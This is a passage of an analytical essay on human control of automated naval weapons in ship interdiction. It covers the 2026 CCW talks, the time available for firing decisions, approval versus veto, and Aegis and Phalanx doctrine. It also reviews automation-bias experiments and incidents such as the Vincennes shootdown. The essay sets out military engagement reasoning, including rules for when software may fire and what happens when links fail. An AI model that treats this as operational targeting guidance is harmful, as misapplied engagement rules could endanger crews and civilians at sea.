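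Human Rights Watch also says that delegates removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final report. The December draft contained none of those words, so delegates must have added them in 2026 before removing them. IANS reports that delegates also deleted a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. That provision would have come closest to covering recommendation systems.

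According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. Turkey said that the report creates no new obligations, does not require constant direct human control, and allows autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding treaty. A state with reservations this broad could endorse the whole report without changing how it uses any weapon.

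### The decision of November 2026

At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted the report to be the basis for treaty negotiations. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that states needed legal clarity to avoid many different national interpretations. Russia said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. It wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

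The treaty's supporters also argued that it was urgent. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that armed forces were already testing and deploying these weapons, and that after a decade of discussion only talks with a deadline would produce rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a negotiating mandate, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. By the review conference, which opened on 16 November, nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

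*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Early on 21 November, this became "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 a.m. both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

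The experts have two years to write this instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to the Turkish news channel Anews. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks its supporters will have to pursue one outside the CCW. Both can be right, because the mandate permits a binding protocol but any member can block one. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. A navy that wants a definition of human control for its own ships will have to write one itself until at least 2028.

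### How little of this applies to interdiction

The CCW applies only in armed conflict, so these texts do not cover a coast guard that fires at a smuggler's engine in peacetime. The September cuts widened this gap by removing a reference to international law in general, which would have included human rights law and its limits on force in peacetime. Whether the texts apply to the American strikes on suspected drug boats depends on the disputed claim that an armed conflict exists.

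The texts also cover only weapons that engage targets, not software that orders a ship to stop, diverts it to another port or recommends holding its crew. They mostly leave out systems that only recommend a shot too, because an operator who approves each shot counts as having intervened. The December draft's measure against automation bias therefore covers only weapons that can act without an operator's approval, although the bias is an obvious danger when an operator has to approve what the software proposes.

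Before the group of experts adopted its report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. On his reading, a ship's gun with both an approval mode and an automatic mode seems to fit the description even while an officer approves every shot, because it can engage targets by itself, while a gun that cannot fire without approval would not fit.

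He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have selected and a category of targets from which the system selects. If a captain selects the Touska and the software aims the gun, a person has chosen the target. If the captain sets the software to disable any tanker that leaves Kharg Island and ignores three warnings, the software selects the target, so the system counts as autonomous.

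Directive 3000.09 applies its standard of human judgement to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as well as to autonomous ones. But it is a policy on weapon systems, so it may not cover a program at headquarters that ranks suspicious ships, even though such a program may shape the whole operation.

### One approval under each account

Suppose a destroyer enforcing a wartime blockade has followed a cargo ship for two hours. The cargo ship has ignored radio warnings and warning shots. The software proposes firing at the engine room, and the gun cannot fire unless an officer approves. The officer checks the log of warnings, watches the ship's speed and hears the master confirm that the engine room is empty. The officer approves after ten minutes' thought.

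The master has also reported that a sailor has a burst appendix and that the vessel is heading for the nearest hospital. The software that summarises radio traffic has no category for medical emergencies, so it files the message under "other", which does not appear on the officer's screen.

In another version of the case, nobody is ill, the software passes on every relevant message, and it would have withdrawn its proposal if the master had reported an emergency. But the officer has 60 proposals to clear and approves this one in 20 seconds without reading it.

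| Account | Careful officer, missing message | Hurried officer, sound software |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes, for Article 36 | Fails: the officer lacks accurate information about the situation | Fails: the officer only presses "fire" |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Probably passes: the decision is conscious and seems lawful on what the officer knows | Fails: the decision is not informed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking: an important reason has no effect on the system | Probably passes, if someone responsible understands the system |
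| ICRC limits | Do not apply: a person approves the target | Do not apply, for the same reason |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably passes | Unclear: "appropriate" sets no minimum |
| September 2026 report | Does not apply to this gun | Does not apply to this gun |

Some of these verdicts are open to argument. A strict reader of Horowitz and Scharre could say that the medical emergency bears on whether the master was clearly refusing to stop, so the careful officer did not know enough to be sure the shot was lawful. If the navy let the software fire by itself, the ICRC's limits would rule out the shot in both versions, because a cargo ship is not a military objective by nature.

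The clearest conflict is between Horowitz and Scharre and the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Horowitz and Scharre examine what the officer knows and decides, so they catch an officer who approves without reading, but they may miss a software fault that hides something from a conscientious officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can detect that fault, but they may accept an officer who contributes nothing as long as the rest of the system works.

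A navy should apply both tests, but to different people. Before approving fire, the officer should be able to say why this ship is a lawful target and what new fact would change the decision. The people who buy the software should feed it messages that its designers did not plan for, such as a report of a burst appendix, and check whether those messages reach the officer. Before firing, the officer should also ask the master directly whether anything prevents the ship from stopping. In the first version, that call would have taken about a minute and revealed the sick sailor.

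## Keeping human control when time is short

It takes about a minute to ask a ship's master whether anything prevents the ship from stopping. That delay matters little when a tanker has an hour left to run, but it is a sixth of the time available when a speedboat is six minutes from foreign waters, and most of the time available when a missile is in the air.

### How long there is to decide

The time available is the remaining distance divided by the speed. The table works it out for four cases.

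| Case | Distance and speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker heading for neutral waters | 12 nautical miles at 12 knots | 60 minutes |
| Smuggler's fast boat heading for a foreign territorial sea | 4 nautical miles at 40 knots | 6 minutes |
| Explosive drone boat heading for a destroyer | 2 nautical miles at 40 knots | 3 minutes |
| Missile heading for a destroyer | 25 kilometres at 300 metres a second | 83 seconds |

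If a patrol takes too long to act against a tanker or fast boat, the vessel enters waters where the patrol is not allowed to stop it, and the state loses its chance to intercept it. Sailors may die if a crew takes too long to respond to an attack by a drone boat or missile.

An officer can't spend all of this time thinking. Of the fast boat's 360 seconds, identifying it might take 60, hailing it 90, firing warning shots 60, and getting permission from headquarters 120. These figures are invented, but none is excessive. They add up to 330 seconds, which leaves 30 to decide whether to fire at the engines. The next table shows how different changes would affect those 30 seconds.

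| What changes | Seconds available | Seconds used before judgement | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 330 | 30 |
| Radar finds the boat at 8 nautical miles | 720 | 330 | 390 |
| The captain may authorise fire without asking headquarters | 360 | 210 | 150 |
| Headquarters considers the request during the hailing and warning shots | 360 | 210 | 150 |
| The boat does 50 knots | 288 | 330 | None (42 short) |

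Earlier detection helps most. Each extra nautical mile of detection range adds 90 seconds without requiring anyone to skip a step. Software can therefore spot the boat sooner or draft the request to headquarters, giving people more time to decide without making any decisions about force.

Delegating authority saves two minutes but removes a second opinion. Navies already accept that trade-off in missile defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes the US Navy's principle of planning centrally but letting lower commanders carry out the plans, so that they can react when time is very short. Asking headquarters for permission during the hailing saves the same two minutes and keeps the second opinion. But headquarters then has to decide before it knows whether the boat will obey, so its permission should apply only if the boat has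 not slowed, and someone on the scene must check that.

At 50 knots, the boat would reach the line before the patrol had finished the four steps one after another, even if the officer spent no time on judgement. That shortage of time does not make firing a last resort, and the state can also let the boat go. The patrol can film it, follow it to the line and pass its track to the neighbouring coast guard. The state may lose an arrest and a cargo of drugs, but in peacetime letting the boat go is the right result when there isn't time for all four steps.

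An officer with 30 seconds left to decide should spend them looking at the boat, having settled everything else first. Half a minute is too short to check a registry, but it is enough to see through binoculars that the boat is full of migrants, which the sensors may not have recorded. It is fair to doubt whether such brief human judgement helps. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that people and computers playing chess together can beat either alone, but that a person with only 30 to 60 seconds a move adds nothing and may introduce errors. A chess computer has the whole board, though, while software at sea may lack information that the officer can see.

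### Approval, veto and advance authorisation

A person can control a system's use of force in three ways. Under approval, the system proposes an action and carries it out only if someone agrees. Under a veto, the system goes ahead unless someone stops it. Under advance authorisation, a person sets limits, such as the type of target, the area, the hours and the number of shots, and the system acts within them without further approval.

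Military writers often call human approval "human in the loop" and a human veto "human on the loop". Montgomery, a US Navy commander, uses the terms this way in *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper written at the Naval War College. American policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

Giving a person a veto over a shot is less safe than requiring their approval, although both let the person prevent it. With a veto, the software still fires if the person is slow, confused or looking at another screen, while an approval requirement stops it from firing until they approve.

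People can be slow to stop an attack. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", yet the investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that another of the ship's missiles passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The strike group had been in the Red Sea for a week and had launched its first attack on Houthi targets only hours before the shootdown.

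The incident is evidence about vetoes, because five minutes is nearly all the time available in the case of the fast boat, and few operators will get such a plain warning. It is not evidence about automatic fire, since people ordered those shots.

Approval suits the tanker, because an hour is long enough to consult headquarters, a lawyer and the tanker's master. It also suits the fast boat if an officer on the scene has the authority to decide. A veto would be wrong for the fast boat, because its crew could be hurt if the officer hesitated. Approval may come too late for the missile, so a navy has to combine the other two forms of control by having an officer turn on the automatic defence in advance and keep the power to stop it.

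### How Aegis and Phalanx fire automatically

Aegis is the combat system on many American warships. It connects the ship's missiles to a radar that can follow more than 100 targets at once, and it can be used against ships and submarines as well as aircraft and missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

Crews set the combat system's automatic behaviour with "doctrine statements", or if-then rules. Montgomery explains that a rule can refer to a contact's position, altitude, course and speed, how close it will pass, and how it responds to an electronic signal used to tell friend from foe. An invented example is "if an unidentified contact is within 20 miles, inbound, below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second, assign a missile to it". The crew writes these rules before deployment, based on what it knows about likely threats, and should revise them when the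 ship moves to another region. A US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, likewise describes people entering doctrine by hand to select the system's automated reactions.

If a contact meets the rules, Aegis can choose a weapon and launch it without further human action. The US Navy deliberately adds human control before launch. A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the launchers, and the captain normally decides whether to engage. Montgomery's interviews with operators suggest that this is partly because they did not fully trust the system. They did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and they knew that rough air or a cluttered coast can make a radar miss real contacts or show false ones.

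Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, used against missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. It automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages them, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says that Phalanx, Aegis and the army's Patriot missile system can all, under defined conditions, attack without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. The crew's main decision is therefore when to switch on the automatic mode.

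Switching a ship's defensive gun to automatic mode too late can be fatal. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an officer noticed the jet turn at 9.07 p.m., the crew put the ship's Phalanx gun on standby at about 9.08, and a lookout reported an incoming missile at 9.09. The captain said he had been keeping the gun in manual mode and had no time to change it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Unnamed sources told the paper that the gun was not in complete working order, so an earlier switch might not have stopped the missiles.

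Keeping automatic mode on also has risks. On 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces fired missiles at the battleship USS Missouri and its escorts. The Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but they did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The Missouri also launched chaff, strips of metal that confuse a missile's radar. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* says the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, which was in an automatic mode, targeted this chaff and fired a burst. Some rounds hit the Missouri.

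The army's Patriot missile batteries had worse trouble in Iraq in 2003. Their crews had trained to trust an automatic mode meant for heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, according to Montgomery, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and commanders then told crews to stop using the fully automatic modes. CNAS describes the operators as "in the loop" and Montgomery describes them as "on the loop", so neither label helps much in working out what the crews did. CNAS also argues that the crews prevented a worse outcome by halting the system once they saw it was going wrong.

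Some navies allow automatic fire only where mistakes are unlikely. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Dutch-made Goalkeeper gun operates in autonomous mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where the target is easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

### Whether missile defence is a model for stopping ships

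Montgomery thinks the navy depends too much on human approval. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to wait for permission, the missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound, and the alarm sounds less than five seconds before impact. A missile that fast covers 25 kilometres in about 25 seconds, so her argument is strong for missile defence. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, goes further and proposes that software check and enforce the rules of engagement, with people able only to override it.

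But the case for letting software fire on missiles depends on facts that don't hold for ships. A missile has nobody aboard and can't respond to a warning, and few innocent objects fly at a warship at 300 metres a second just above the waves. A tanker has a crew who may die, and its master can hear a warning and obey it. Waters under blockade are also full of innocent ships, much as the sky over Iraq was full of allied aircraft. Officers may also have more time to decide, as they did when the USS Spruance stopped the Touska and they had five or six hours.

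Having only six minutes to stop a smuggler's fast boat is not a reason to let software fire, even if it feels like an emergency. If the officer does nothing, the boat gets away and the arrest is lost, but no one is killed.

The explosive drone boat is much more like a missile. If the destroyer must stop it at least half a nautical mile away to escape the blast, the three minutes become 135 seconds. If a camera operator takes 60 seconds to look for anyone at the wheel, and a warning by radio and gunfire takes another 30, the officer has 45 seconds left to approve the shot. The officer could not approve each shot against six boats at once, because there would be only about 22 seconds per boat for all three steps.

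The officer could then approve firing on the group instead of on each boat, by deciding that these six are attacking and letting the software divide the shots among them. A seventh boat that appears later would need a separate decision, because it might be a fishing boat trying to get out of the way. If even group approval takes too long, an automatic defence is justified for the minutes that the attack lasts, because people on the destroyer will otherwise die.

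The current Phalanx gun has an extra camera sensor that lets it counter small fast surface craft, according to *MK-15 Phalanx*. The same page lists only missiles and fast aircraft as targets that the gun engages automatically. Whether a navy should let it engage boats automatically too depends on how well the sensor can distinguish a drone boat from a crewed one, and there are no published error rates for that.

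### Making the decision beforehand

A navy can also make the decision earlier, when nobody is in a hurry. Van Diggelen and colleagues, of the Dutch research institute TNO, distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise when it does. Prior control gives people time to think, which they may not have during realtime control, but less information about the situation. The researchers recommend making as many decisions as possible early and keeping the ability to adjust them later.

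Van Diggelen and colleagues also ask when a machine stops carrying out a person's decision and starts making its own. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision, because someone chose the target before launch. It is harder to classify a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to "neutralize" any contact that it classifies as a threat. They see a spectrum with no clear boundary. The uncrewed vessel falls at the end where the machine decides, which is wrong for interdiction because the officer should judge whether a contact is a threat.

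Soldiers may prefer some prior control. When the TNO researchers had eight soldiers work with simulated robots in virtual reality, several said that human control mattered to them but should not require them to approve many of a robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. A ship's crew would have the same difficulty with an uncrewed boat over the horizon.

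In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises a system's future actions for a period when nobody can supervise it, because events move either too fast or so slowly that attention fails. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives stating which treatments they want if they can no longer decide. One of her less controversial examples is a set of rules for a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship.

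Preparing the directive matters as much as the directive itself. A commander, lawyers, engineers and other specialists would run scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that a person can follow each choice. The directive would then describe the system, the conditions in which it may operate, the permitted missions, the applicable law, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, and who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety, the recovery of a damaged vessel, and the records that the system must hand over when contact resumes. The commander who signs needs close knowledge of the system, and more senior commanders need at least to understand its main decision points. Devitt adds that a commander who signs after receiving only partial information has not made a free decision.

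Suppose a navy writes such a directive for an uncrewed boat that will watch a fishing ground for two days with a poor communications link. The directive could let the boat follow and film any vessel and broadcast one approved message, but forbid it to enter another state's waters or to fire. Devitt asks whether a vessel on a secret mission should reveal itself to help people in distress. The directive should settle this too, and at sea the answer should nearly always be yes.

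The comparison with medicine is weak in one respect, because a patient signs a directive about their own treatment, while a commander signs one about what will happen to somebody else's crew. Devitt replies that commanders run risks too, since they may face legal responsibility and lasting guilt. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but they don't give the crew any say. The comparison works better for restrictions. Patients first used care directives to refuse unwanted treatment, and a control directive is easiest to justify when it lists what the system may not do.

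A looser method is to set a general status for autonomous weapons. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, proposes that commanders use the weapons control statuses that air defence units already have. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. That can make sense where nobody else should be flying, but in a shipping lane it would expose nearly every merchant ship to attack.

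### When circumstances change after the decision

The main objection to deciding early is that the facts may change before the force arrives. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve patients' outcomes, because illness changes quickly and few conversations about care cover enough possibilities. War is no easier to predict. She answers that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a small set of functions that people can plan for.

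One way to judge an advance decision to use force is to compare the time before the weapon strikes with how quickly the facts behind the decision can change. A shell fired from two nautical miles away lands within seconds of the order. A torpedo travelling five nautical miles at 40 knots takes seven and a half minutes, which is long enough for a tanker's master to stop the engine and report this by radio. A mine may explode weeks after the decision to lay it.

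A commander can safely decide beforehand which registries to check, because a ship's hull number will be the same next week. The commander can also set the legal authority for a stop, the area and the maximum number of rounds, as long as these decisions expire. No directive can settle in advance whether the master is obeying or how many people are in the engine room, because both can change within a minute.

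Sometimes an operator can see that a target was misidentified only seconds before impact. CNAS recounts an American air attack on a radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. The crew of an F-15E launched a weapon that one of them steered using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The decision to attack had been reasonable given the coordinates the crew had received, and the church survived only because the officer could still divert the weapon after launch.

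A navy that sends a torpedo or an armed drone boat after a merchant ship should be able to recall the weapon while it is running. If it can't, someone should ask before launch whether the attack would still be right if the ship stopped when the weapon was halfway there. It would not be right if the only ground for attack was the ship's refusal to stop.

### When the clock runs out or the link fails

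Every system needs a default, a rule for what to do when nobody responds. Engineers often choose it late in a project, although it may determine the outcome of more cases than any officer does.

Good defaults begin with an early warning. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* calls for cutoffs that can end a mission and for warnings early enough that a person can respond before anything irreversible happens. For the fast boat, if the steps take 330 seconds and the officer should have at least 60 more to think, the warning must come at least 390 seconds before the boat reaches the line. At 40 knots, the boat covers about 4.3 nautical miles in that time. If a boat first appears closer to the line than that, the patrol should follow and report it, and the software should not propose firing at it.

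The pressure to skip steps is greatest when the link to an uncrewed vessel fails. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact, but it let them attack targets an operator had already chosen. The rule for interdiction should be stricter. If an officer approves nine rounds and the link fails after the third, approval for the other six should lapse, because the officer can no longer see whether the ship is slowing or send an order to cease fire.

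A vessel that loses contact with its operator should lock its weapons but keep doing everything else. Stopping in a shipping lane would endanger others, so it should go on avoiding collisions, stay clear of the suspect, record what it sees and try its backup radio. It can follow the suspect as far as a preset boundary and then go to an agreed meeting point. When contact returns, the weapons should stay locked until an operator has looked at the scene and given a new order. The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate its functions, and both matter most when contact returns.

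If an armed uncrewed boat must hold fire when it loses its link to the officer, some smugglers will buy jammers and some will escape. But if the boat could fire without approval after losing the link, a broken aerial could get a crew killed, and an enemy could create an incident by jamming the boat near a fishing fleet. A navy worried about jamming can send a crewed ship or aircraft within sight of the suspect, which also restores the officer's view.

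Locking the gun is harder to defend when people depend on it for protection. Suppose sailors are climbing a tanker's side under the cover of an armed uncrewed boat, a speedboat turns towards them, and the boat's link to the destroyer drops. The best remedy is to give the team leader a short-range control before the boarding begins. Shephard asks who commands the uncrewed systems when the mother ship is lost, and a navy should have a list of named people who would take over. At least one of them should be close by, because a distant headquarters may lose the link at the same moment as the destroyer.

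### Whether silence counts as consent

Software that asks an officer for permission to fire has to treat silence as a yes or a no. Suppose it makes 100 proposals to fire, of which an attentive officer would refuse ten, and the officer doesn't answer 20 in time. If those 20 are a random sample, the officer would have refused about two and approved the rest. The software will wrongly fire on about two ships if it treats silence as consent, and will fail to fire on about 18 approved targets if it treats silence as refusal.

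The 20 unanswered proposals are unlikely to be a random sample, because people take longest over the cases that trouble them. An officer who is still thinking when time runs out is, if anything, showing doubt. If half of the ten bad proposals are among the 20, treating silence as consent would mean wrongly firing on five ships.

Silence can fairly count as permission when the silent party agreed to that rule beforehand, knows the deadline and is able to answer. For example, Liberia agreed to let the United States board after two hours without a reply, and a state can end a boarding and apologise for it. Neither an officer with a jammed radio or sixty other proposals to clear nor a ship's master who has not understood the language of a warning meets these conditions.

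The defaults should depend on what happens if they are wrong.

| What the software is waiting for | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|
| Permission to ask a ship a routine question by radio | Send the question and record that nobody approved it |
| Permission to order a ship to stop | Keep following and alert a second officer |
| Permission to fire at an engine | Do not fire |
| Renewal of a ship's detention | Alert a senior officer, then release the ship at a fixed time unless it may endanger others |
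| A veto while the automatic missile defence is on | Fire |

Only the missile defence system fires if the operator does not respond. The permission for that shot comes from the officer who switched on the automatic mode, not from the operator's silence, so the log should record that officer's name, when and why they switched it on, and when it is due to be switched off.

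## Whether operators can overrule a wrong recommendation

Requiring an officer's approval before a gun fires prevents a wrong shot only if the officer notices that the recommendation is wrong and refuses it. People sometimes accept bad advice because it came from a machine (automation bias) or reject good advice for the same reason (algorithm aversion).

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, wrote an influential account of automation bias in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), drawing mainly on aviation. She argued that once a computer offers a solution, people tend to ignore evidence against it or not look for any, and that time pressure makes this worse. She advised against high levels of automation where conditions change fast and the software is imperfect, and wanted operators to take an active part in working out the answer.

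### Civilians in simulated tasks

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which most volunteers changed their answers when a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. The volunteers played drone operators, 135 of them in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

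When the robot disagreed, the laboratory volunteers changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online volunteers in 67.3 per cent. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but only 53.8 per cent of final answers were when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The robot had told the volunteers that it could make mistakes, yet the online group rated it better at the task than themselves. Its appearance made little difference. Volunteers changed 67.9 per cent of the answers disputed by a talking humanoid, and 65.1 per cent of those disputed by a machine that gave its verdict in a text box, which is closer to what a warship's console would look like.

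The volunteers had seen each image for less than a second, could not look again and never learned whether they had been right, so it was reasonable for them to follow an adviser that seemed competent. The experiments measure how people behave when they have no independent evidence. An officer who can radio the ship or send a helicopter is better off than the volunteers, but one who has only the software's screen is in much the same position.

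Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. But their volunteers had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most of them still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start. An officer who judges first will therefore probably gain little without solid evidence to base the judgement on.

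*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify an aircraft with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

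Giving watch officers half a day's introduction to AI might therefore make them worse at spotting the AI's errors. The experiment did not test this directly, because it compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and did not teach anyone.

Experiments like these can show that a tendency exists and which conditions strengthen it, and they are cheap enough to repeat with thousands of people, but they cannot show how often a trained officer would accept a wrong recommendation to fire. Training and fear of killing someone could make an officer more careful than a volunteer, while fatigue and a superior's expectations could have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and would probably do it much as anyone else would. A later comparison with cadets casts doubt on that assumption.

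### Cadets and soldiers

The later study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken recommendation, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). They scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge and more often checked the software's stated confidence. They were also more enthusiastic about AI than the public, so their scepticism about particular answers did not come from disliking the technology.

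The comparison does not fully support the headline. West Point had made AI a special theme of its 2024–25 academic year, but cadets were not randomly assigned to receive training, and people admitted to West Point differ from the public in many other ways. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could work but that cadets are probably not representative of the military. Checking the software's stated confidence helps only if that figure is properly calibrated.

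Long familiarity with an adviser may not help people resist its recommendations either. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a field study in which 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose, on a five-point scale, how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a fictional war. The assistant recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answers, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human.

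The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time, 28 moved again, and 16 ended where they had begun. Some of people's deference to software may therefore be ordinary deference to a teammate. The second result also suggests that showing the officer the best case against a recommendation, along with the case for it, could be a simple safeguard. The study did not present the two cases together, and every cadet heard the advice in the same order, so this proposal still needs a trial.

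Soldiers can also trust software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a real military targeting aid. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and weaker when the recommendations came with explanations.

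This is the most realistic of the experiments, and it gives good reason not to assume that every officer will approve whatever the software recommends. But hesitating over a strike that would kill many civilians is often correct, since the law requires more care when more lives are at risk. Reducing aversion to the software's advice also helps only if people accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice. An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, for instance by listing three signs of blockade running that all come from one false position.

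Relying on software can also change how people judge without it. In the last of three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and even applied its bias to ambiguous cases. An officer who has spent six months with a program biased against one ship registry may keep distrusting that registry when the program is off, in which case the officer's second opinion would not be an independent check.

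Teams can also follow wrong recommendations. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes an experiment in which flight crews used either automated cues or a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews with automation followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. This matters on a warship, where a junior sailor who speaks up is often the last safeguard.

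None of these experiments tested naval officers deciding whether to stop a ship. Evidence from real warships comes mainly from accident investigations. These provide more detail but cannot show how often crews catch errors, because nobody investigates the watches on which they do.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system described earlier, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing some 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the crew had believed several things that the tapes contradicted. This finding conflicts with the common use of the case as an example of a crew obeying a machine.

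| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent towards the ship |
| Identification code | Only Mode III, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100, which Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off the centre line | The aircraft had left its route and was moving to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis could not identify types | An F-14 |

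The crew also thought the airliner was flying at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Its actual speed near the end of its flight was about 380 knots.

The mistake about the code came first. In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. An operator on the Vincennes queried the aircraft soon after it took off from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian and a military airfield. The area he queried stayed near the runway as the aircraft flew away. He picked up a military code once, possibly from a plane on the ground, and announced an F-14. Another operator then labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the ship's large screens.

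A sailor on the Vincennes, not Aegis, had made this identification. It was a guess, but once it was on the screens it looked like any other system data. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that entering the F-14 in the system created a "positive, authoritative identification". Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that software which sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead people further down the chain to use force, and the sailor's guess had the same effect after it entered the system.

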